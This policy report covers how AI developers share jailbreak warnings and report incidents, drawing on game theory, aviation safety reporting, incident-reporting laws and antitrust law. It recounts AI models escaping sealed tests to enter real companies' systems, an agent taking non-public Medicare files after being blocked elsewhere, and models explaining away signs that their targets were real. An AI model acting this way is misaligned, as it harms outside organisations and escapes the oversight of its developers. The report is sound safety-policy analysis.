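| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A lab that found the virus jailbreak might label its warning AMBER+STRICT while other companies fixed their models, then release a less detailed version as CLEAR. The labels have no legal force of their own, but other companies may stop trusting a company that ignores them and stop sending it sensitive information. The labels cover only who may see the information. Rules on what recipients may do with it are in the Forum's agreement.

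The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a similar process for warnings that companies give the government. Companies can voluntarily report incidents or vulnerabilities. CISA staff sort and analyse the reports, add context and share the results more widely, according to CISA's (2025) fact sheet on sharing AI security information.

There is little research on whether such exchanges prevent attacks, but two investigations show what can go wrong. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA programme that exchanges technical signs of attacks between computers. Participation was at its lowest since 2017. The volume of signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing, which shows that an exchange with many members can depend on very few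 of them.

*Helping hands* (Xander Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people who shared information about online attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of what the group distributed came from existing industry sources. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58% of the web addresses on the group's blocklist when the group listed them, but only 25% of those related to COVID-19, the group's original purpose. The group added the most new information when it focused on a specific danger, which supports the Forum's narrow scope. However, the study measured whether the information was new and did not show how many attacks it stopped.

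### The planned AI-ISAC

The Forum's channel connects developers, but hospitals and banks also need to hear about flaws in the models they use. If someone discovers how to hide instructions in documents that a model reads, a developer could alert its competitors through the Forum, but it would need another channel to warn a hospital that uses such a model to draft letters to patients.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC to fill this gap. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan divided the task among the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could exchange warnings through it and brief the government, which could then alert operators of hospitals,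 power grids and other essential services.

The government does not appear to have opened the center yet. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still going through the government and that he knew of no launch date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). Officials were considering several designs and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. A private organisation has used the name AI-ISAC since it launched in October 2025, which may confuse companies looking for the federal center.

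Two existing organisations doubt that a new center is needed. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the ISAC for information technology companies (IT-ISAC), argues for using existing centers. Meserole, of the Forum, told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than building new institutions. A new center might compete with both organisations' channels, but they have a point about trust, which takes years to build. However, the current channels cover different groups. The Forum includes the main US developers but no hospitals, and the hospitals in the health sector's ISAC don't automatically learn what developers find. A formal link between the two could serve much of the purpose of the proposed AI-ISAC.

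Rebecca Hersman argues for an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report that proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector and putting CISA in charge of helping to protect it. The White House has also started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA already works with operators of essential services, but it was missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force in November. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA.

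### Why a lab might stay silent

Even a well-designed channel fails if everyone waits for others to use it. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, companies that share what they have learned can each reach the same level of security while spending less. But each gains even more by receiving information without giving any, which economists call free riding. If enough companies do this, sharing breaks down and they invest too little in security. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that companies need some further incentive to share.

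Sharing warnings can be modeled as a game between two labs. Every month, each lab finds a new jailbreak and decides whether to tell the other. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lab that shares loses 2 points in staff time, legal review and advantage over a competitor. The lab that receives the warning gains 5 points because it can fix its model before anyone attacks it.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B stays silent |
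|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If Lab B shares, Lab A gains 3 by sharing and 5 by staying silent. If Lab B stays silent, Lab A loses 2 by sharing and nothing by staying silent. Lab A is therefore better off by 2 if it stays silent, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

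Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each lab shares every month until the other fails to, and then never shares again. Each lab must then weigh the larger gain from withholding this month against losing all future warnings from the other. The weight it gives the future is its discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a gain next month is worth 90% as much as the same gain today. A low δ can mean that the lab is impatient or that it expects the relationship to end soon.

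A lab that always shares gains 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A lab that stays silent gains 5 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ must be at least 0.4.

The minimum discount factor at which sharing can last equals the sender's loss divided by the receiver's gain, which is 2/5, or 0.4. If legal protection and a simple reporting form cut the sender's loss to 1, the threshold falls to 0.2. If a warning would reveal a valuable training method and the loss rises to 4, the threshold is 0.8. The companies' lawyers can therefore affect whether sharing lasts as much as the companies' goodwill does. In September 2026, a defence bill reportedly included a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

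The simple game assumes that each lab knows when the other is hiding something, but in practice a lab that sends no warning may have found nothing. If each hidden jailbreak has a one-in-four chance of coming to light, and nobody makes a false accusation, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. Tests by outsiders or competitors would help, because finding a flaw that the developer never mentioned would raise questions about what the developer knew.

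Meeting the threshold also does not guarantee sharing. If each lab expects the other to stay silent, neither has a reason to start, however much both care about the future. An organisation such as the Forum can help by getting everyone to start at the same time. With six members, one warning can also help five companies with little more effort than telling one. The others could exclude a member that never contributes, though a silent member is harder to notice in a larger group.

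A developer can have a reason to warn others about distillation, which is copying a model by training on its outputs, even if it gets no warnings in return. When Anthropic tells OpenAI about a company copying models this way, it helps a competitor but also slows down a rival of both. Sharing is worthwhile if slowing the rival helps Anthropic more than sharing hurts it. The incentive is weaker for jailbreaks and dangerous training methods, where most of the benefit goes to someone else.

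### Developers outside the agreement

Only six of the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored belong to the Forum. The other six include xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). If a jailbreak works on both Claude and xAI's Grok, Anthropic can use the Forum to warn Google but not xAI.

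In February the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing warnings with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. Each new company would bring more findings and more models to protect, but also more people who could leak a dangerous jailbreak. The Forum could start by giving newcomers warnings about flaws that members have already fixed, then give them more access as they contribute warnings of their own.

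Companies are also forming other groups. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). In July more than 30 companies, but none of those three, joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by Nvidia (Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Its members include Microsoft, IBM and Dell, and it aims to build open tools for defending against attacks (Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, but the Forum's confidentiality rules limit what it can pass between them.

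Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, benefit most from warnings they receive before release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter on the day it hears about a jailbreak. A developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it and remove its safeguards. After release, the businesses that run the model for customers also need warnings, because they can add their own filters, but the Forum's agreement does not cover them.

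Chinese developers are the hardest to include. The Forum's members are all American, and some of them use its channel to defend against Chinese competitors. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai puts the phrase "adversarial distillation" in quotation marks and presents the cooperation as an effort to curb Chinese companies. Apart from political distrust, sharing is difficult because a collection of working jailbreaks is also a set of instructions for attacking US models. Meserole says companies need clearer guidance on what export control and antitrust law allow them to share.

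Leaving Chinese developers out puts others at risk too, because if a jailbreak gets a widely available Chinese model to help with a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. The disclosure of many-shot jailbreaking suggests a partial solution. Developers can warn one another privately, fix their own models and then publish enough for others to protect theirs. Every lab then gets the warning without having to join an American organisation, but labs outside the group get it last, at the same time as attackers.

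## Reporting incidents and near misses

When a company shares a warning only with its own staff, other companies can remain exposed to the same danger. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines.

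The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976 and collects reports of near misses and hazards from anyone in aviation. AI has no equivalent, although new laws require developers to report some of the worst incidents.

### How a near miss reaches someone who can fix it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helps fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, runs it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so few would willingly report their own mistakes to it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that a third party can protect reporters' anonymity, which encourages more people to come forward.

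Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain at Los Angeles turns towards closed pavement because she can hardly see the painted X that marks it. She stops in time and sends NASA a report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the report within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event and may phone her to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries her name, as proof that she filed the report. It removes anything else that could identify her and destroys the original.

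If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can remove it. In 2023 they sent one about markings of this kind at Los Angeles. NASA could not have ordered a change, but the airport replied that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

The pilot also gets limited protection. If the FAA learns of her mistake from another source, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

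- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes that did little damage, which the authorities would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

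ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful. Many go into a public database, and NASA uses them for a monthly newsletter and for research. NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

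### Accident investigation and the limits of voluntary reports

Accident reporting is separate and compulsory. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that certain occurrences require notice to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents. Its investigators then collect evidence themselves, so they do not depend on what the people involved choose to tell them.

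Accident investigators also act before they have a full explanation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace in March, held a 33-hour hearing that summer and finished its investigation in early 2026.

An investigation explains one disaster thoroughly. ASRS collects reports of thousands of minor events, some of which might have come before a disaster, but it receives only what people decide to report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, cautions that people often treat ASRS reports as statistically valid data when they are not. For example, annual reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the fall is weak evidence that each flight had become safer.

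Reading the reports also takes people and money. Before 2018, InvestigateWest, a US newsroom, reported that the staff fully processed only about 20% of the reports and that funding had been flat since 1997. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Why five labs can see what one misses

Pooling reports helps most with rare failures. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records an average of once every 2 million sessions. A lab that has run 1 million sessions has about a 39% chance of having seen this failure at least once (1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^1,000,000). Five such labs have run 5 million sessions between them, so the chance that at least one has seen it is about 92% (1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^5,000,000).

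Pooling also makes a clean record more informative because it covers more sessions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n sessions without a failure is about e^−np, which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n sessions with no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Sessions | Chance of at least one failure, if the rate is 1 in 2 million | Upper bound after no failures |
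|---|---|---|
| 1 million (one lab) | 39% | 3 per million |
| 5 million (five labs) | 92% | 0.6 per million |

A lab with 1 million clean sessions thus cannot exclude a rate six times as high as the real one in this example.

Both gains depend on the labs having the same failure rate. If only Lab A's model has the fault, the other 4 million sessions leave the chance of detection at 39%. Similarly, 5 million clean sessions put the average rate below 0.6 per million, but Lab A's own rate could still be as high as 3 per million. Labs often share faults, but someone has to test each model to find out whether they share a particular one.

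The calculation also assumes that a lab notices every failure, which looks especially doubtful after the incidents of 2026. If each lab notices only one failure in ten, the five labs' chance of detection falls from 92% to 22%.

### What the law requires developers to report

Four sets of incident-reporting rules apply, or soon will. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems. The EU Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to meet this duty.

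| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (since January 2026) | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
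| **RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Largely the same list | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Article 73** (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country of the incident | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Set by member states; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the main provider duties |
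| **EU code of practice** | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same as Article 73 | None for breaking the code itself; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act |

These rules leave out most of what ASRS collects. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Near misses generally don't have to be reported. The main exception in California is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this even if no one was hurt.

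Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

None of the four offers reporters a waiver of penalties like the FAA's. A developer that candidly describes its own failure may be supplying evidence against itself. CBS News reported in October that US regulators had already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. California keeps reports out of the public record, but this does not protect the developer from action by the state itself.

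### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted days. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

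The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it began notifying the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, though it could reach only two at first. It published an account on 30 July.

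Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests, had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, booby-trapped software reached 15 outside systems.

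The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular had missed them for up to three months, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

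All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. Pooling reports works best in cases like this, because any other developer running the same tests with the same open connection would have faced the same hazard. Anthropic would have had little reason to suspect the hazard from its own results, since only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review caused an incident.

Other organisations had similar problems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

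According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave its environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and to watch the model in real time. METR received access to records and permission to question employees. Anthropic promised clear criteria for what it will report about its models' behaviour and when.

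### The Australian Medicare breach

OpenAI also searched its past records and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. Researchers had asked the agent to find out about public spending on medicine. When it could not get non-public data from one Australian agency, it moved on to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files.

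Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct most of what followed. Dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls a day later than in some reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
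| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. It wanted to finish investigating first so it could give the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents.

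OpenAI's email about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told parliament that employees had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that telling government officials directly would have been more appropriate (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

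The known damage was limited. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had no evidence that the agent had seen personal information when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have affected three other government systems. Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

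The government was also slow. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Services Australia has itself been slow to report data breaches. An audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon said that the company now reports such incidents immediately and that staff can stop training at once if a model goes online in a way it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting in Australia, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

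In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions by AI agents (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)). This is weaker than the plan for compulsory reporting that The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes. The government plans legislation for 2027, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

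If Australia includes misaligned behaviour, its law will cover more incidents than those in the table above. The Medicare breach injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would probably not have been reportable in California or New York. Article 73 would not have applied because the portal was not a high-risk AI system. The breach best fits the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the report would have gone to Brussels even though the website was in Canberra. None of the four sets of rules is designed to warn the organisation whose system a model has entered.

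### Incident databases and the NIST workshop

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of AI failures. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before publication. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the database's executive director. One incident can have several reports; the Medicare breach, listed as incident 1707, has five.

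A collection like this can show that a kind of failure exists, but it has the same statistical weakness as ASRS, and fewer of its reports come from people who were there. McGregor points out that a count of incidents also means little without a measure of use. Self-driving cars, for example, are becoming safer per mile, but companies are putting more of them on the road, so the total number of crashes could still rise.

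McGregor also explains why companies share some failures more readily than others. They work together on security flaws because this makes all their products safer from attackers. They also need records of accidents and malfunctions, but those records can help someone sue them. He suggests that governments start with their own failures, since they use AI widely and have a direct interest in knowing when it goes wrong.

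He gave the talk on 14 May 2026 at a workshop on AI incident management held by NIST. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked the agency to help add AI to the standards and practices that incident response teams follow. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories of incident and a workstream for each:

- **Attacks on AI:** someone compromises an AI system, for example by stealing a model or planting hidden instructions. NIST plans to update its existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents to cover these cases.
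- **Misuse and malfunction:** the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. NIST plans new recommendations for responding to these incidents, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

Under the working definitions, an attack counts as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system, so a near miss that defenders stop at the last moment can qualify. A malfunction counts only if it caused harm, so an agent's failed attempt to enter the Medicare portal would not have counted, although its developer would have had just as much to learn from it.

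The categories also divide a single event between two groups of specialists. The Medicare breach was a malfunction for OpenAI but an ordinary intrusion for Services Australia. Both workstreams concern how to respond to incidents, and neither would require anyone to report them.

At the same workshop, Violet Turri, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed something closer to the aviation model (*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, 2026). She suggested a compulsory repository, under federal oversight, of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, alongside a channel that would remove the names of engineers and whistleblowers who describe failures. These would be AI counterparts to the NTSB and ASRS. Anonymity would be hard to achieve, as in the Forum's small group, because perhaps a dozen people know how a particular unreleased model behaved on a given day.

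### Fast notice or thorough notice

Anthropic's experience gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's warning at the workshop about hasty deadlines. In July the company said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after closer study showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. Its hurried search had also missed the fourth incident. A regulator who relied on the July account might have told developers to seal their test environments and given too little attention to the models.

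But the July notice was right that a model had been in the affected organisations' systems, which was what they most needed to know. Anthropic began contacting them three days after finding the incidents, and the two it reached could start repairs without knowing what the model had believed. OpenAI chose to investigate first, and Services Australia ran a portal for at least 29 days, unaware that it had a flaw OpenAI knew about. Another attacker could have found the same flaw. Anthropic had to correct its mistake publicly six weeks later.

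Late notice did more damage in these cases, and a deadline does not have to force a choice between speed and accuracy. The first notice can simply state which system was involved, when the incident happened, what the model reached and whom to call. The explanation can follow later, so the Forum's objection is weak for the first report, though sound for the final one. The EU code works this way, with a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report.

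Very short deadlines could produce many vague alerts, which would slow the work of confirming real flaws. Services Australia needed several days to confirm one even from a fairly specific email. Rules could limit this by requiring immediate notice only when a model has entered someone else's system or when harm is still spreading. They should also specify where to send the notice, because an email to a mailbox that staff check once a day can sit unread for a third of a 72-hour deadline.

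Even a strict deadline would have removed only part of the delay in Australia. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward by 14 days and a 72-hour limit by 26. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery may even discourage a company from looking for incidents. The FAA's 10-day limit runs from when a pilot knew or should have known of the violation. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to check their records before a competitor's disclosure prompts them to.

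## Competition law, liability and confidentiality

When an engineer at an AI developer wants to warn a competitor about a flaw, the developer's lawyers usually want to review the message first. Suppose the engineer writes that the lab's next model, due in March, has a dangerous jailbreak, and that the lab will hold the model back until every competitor has fixed the same flaw. The jailbreak is technical information that helps others protect their users. The release date, however, could help competitors plan around the launch, and by promising to wait, the lab invites them to agree to restrict supply. A lawyer with enough time would delete the date and the promise and send the rest, but a busy one may block the whole message.

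### What competitors may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing how they harm competition with how they help it. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that the central question is whether a collaboration harms consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Outcomes depend on the facts of each case, but they usually follow roughly this pattern:

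| Exchange between labs | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and a way to block it | Low | Each lab can protect its own product, and learns nothing about prices or plans |
| Technical signs of fraudulent accounts | Low | Same reason, if each lab decides for itself what to do about them |
| Safety test results for an unreleased model | Moderate | They may reveal what a competitor will launch, and when |
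| A joint decision to refuse a customer | High | It may be an illegal boycott |
| Future prices, release dates or research plans | High | Competitors could use them to avoid competing |
| An agreement to delay or limit new models | Very high | It restricts output, so a court might find it illegal per se |

The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked regulators to protect information exchanges about AI misuse, but to keep treating those about future prices, output and innovation plans as highly suspect.

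In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They had found that some companies hesitated to share signs of cyberattacks with competitors because of legal advice. The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

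Twenty months later, Congress still created an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, because a statement by federal agencies cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing or protect companies from claims under state law (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in the online journal Just Security, 2026). The exemption covers the exchange of cyber threat indicators, such as the address of a server that attackers use, and of defensive measures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

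A lab could probably rely on the Act to share the network addresses of people trying to steal its model. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus fits the Act much less well. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), which Senator Schiff's office published to promote a new bill, says the law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats.

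### An exemption that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. (Lawyers call the Act "CISA 2015", which is easily confused with the agency CISA.) Since then the Act has alternated between short renewals and lapses. Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), and a stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap that would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

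Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Trump administration wants a longer renewal and that 35 business groups have asked Congress for a ten-year one. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop the agency CISA from taking actions he considers a threat to free speech.

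A retroactive renewal of CISA 2015 can protect a company that shared a warning while the law had lapsed, but the company's lawyers could not have counted on that when they approved the warning. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* notes that a lapse raises the legal risk particularly for sharing between private companies.

The agencies have offered even less certainty on AI. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security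 points out that both often take months, and attackers may also find the jailbreak in that time.

The Frontier Model Forum's handling of distillation shows these effects. Its director told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify who is copying their models, and had not discussed how to counter the copying. The reason may be, as the table suggests, that each lab can decide for itself how to use a shared list of suspicious accounts, but a joint plan to cut off a customer looks like a boycott.

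### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The dispute over whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety became public on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that day urging AI companies to slow development together, which carries a much greater antitrust risk than sharing warnings. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but Altman said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

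Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their evidence includes an earlier statement, from July, in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked for government support for a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

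To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Amodei was asking for permission to hold the talks. The complaint does not challenge the exchange of jailbreaks. The suit still gives lawyers a reason for caution. Private plaintiffs can sue without any regulator's consent, so FTC guidance would not have prevented this suit, and they can collect three times their losses if they win.

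Officials reacted coolly to the request for a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

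### The cases for and against an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, contains anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. The Chamber, a business group, asked them whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, including prompt business review letters. One preferred direct regulation of AI. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

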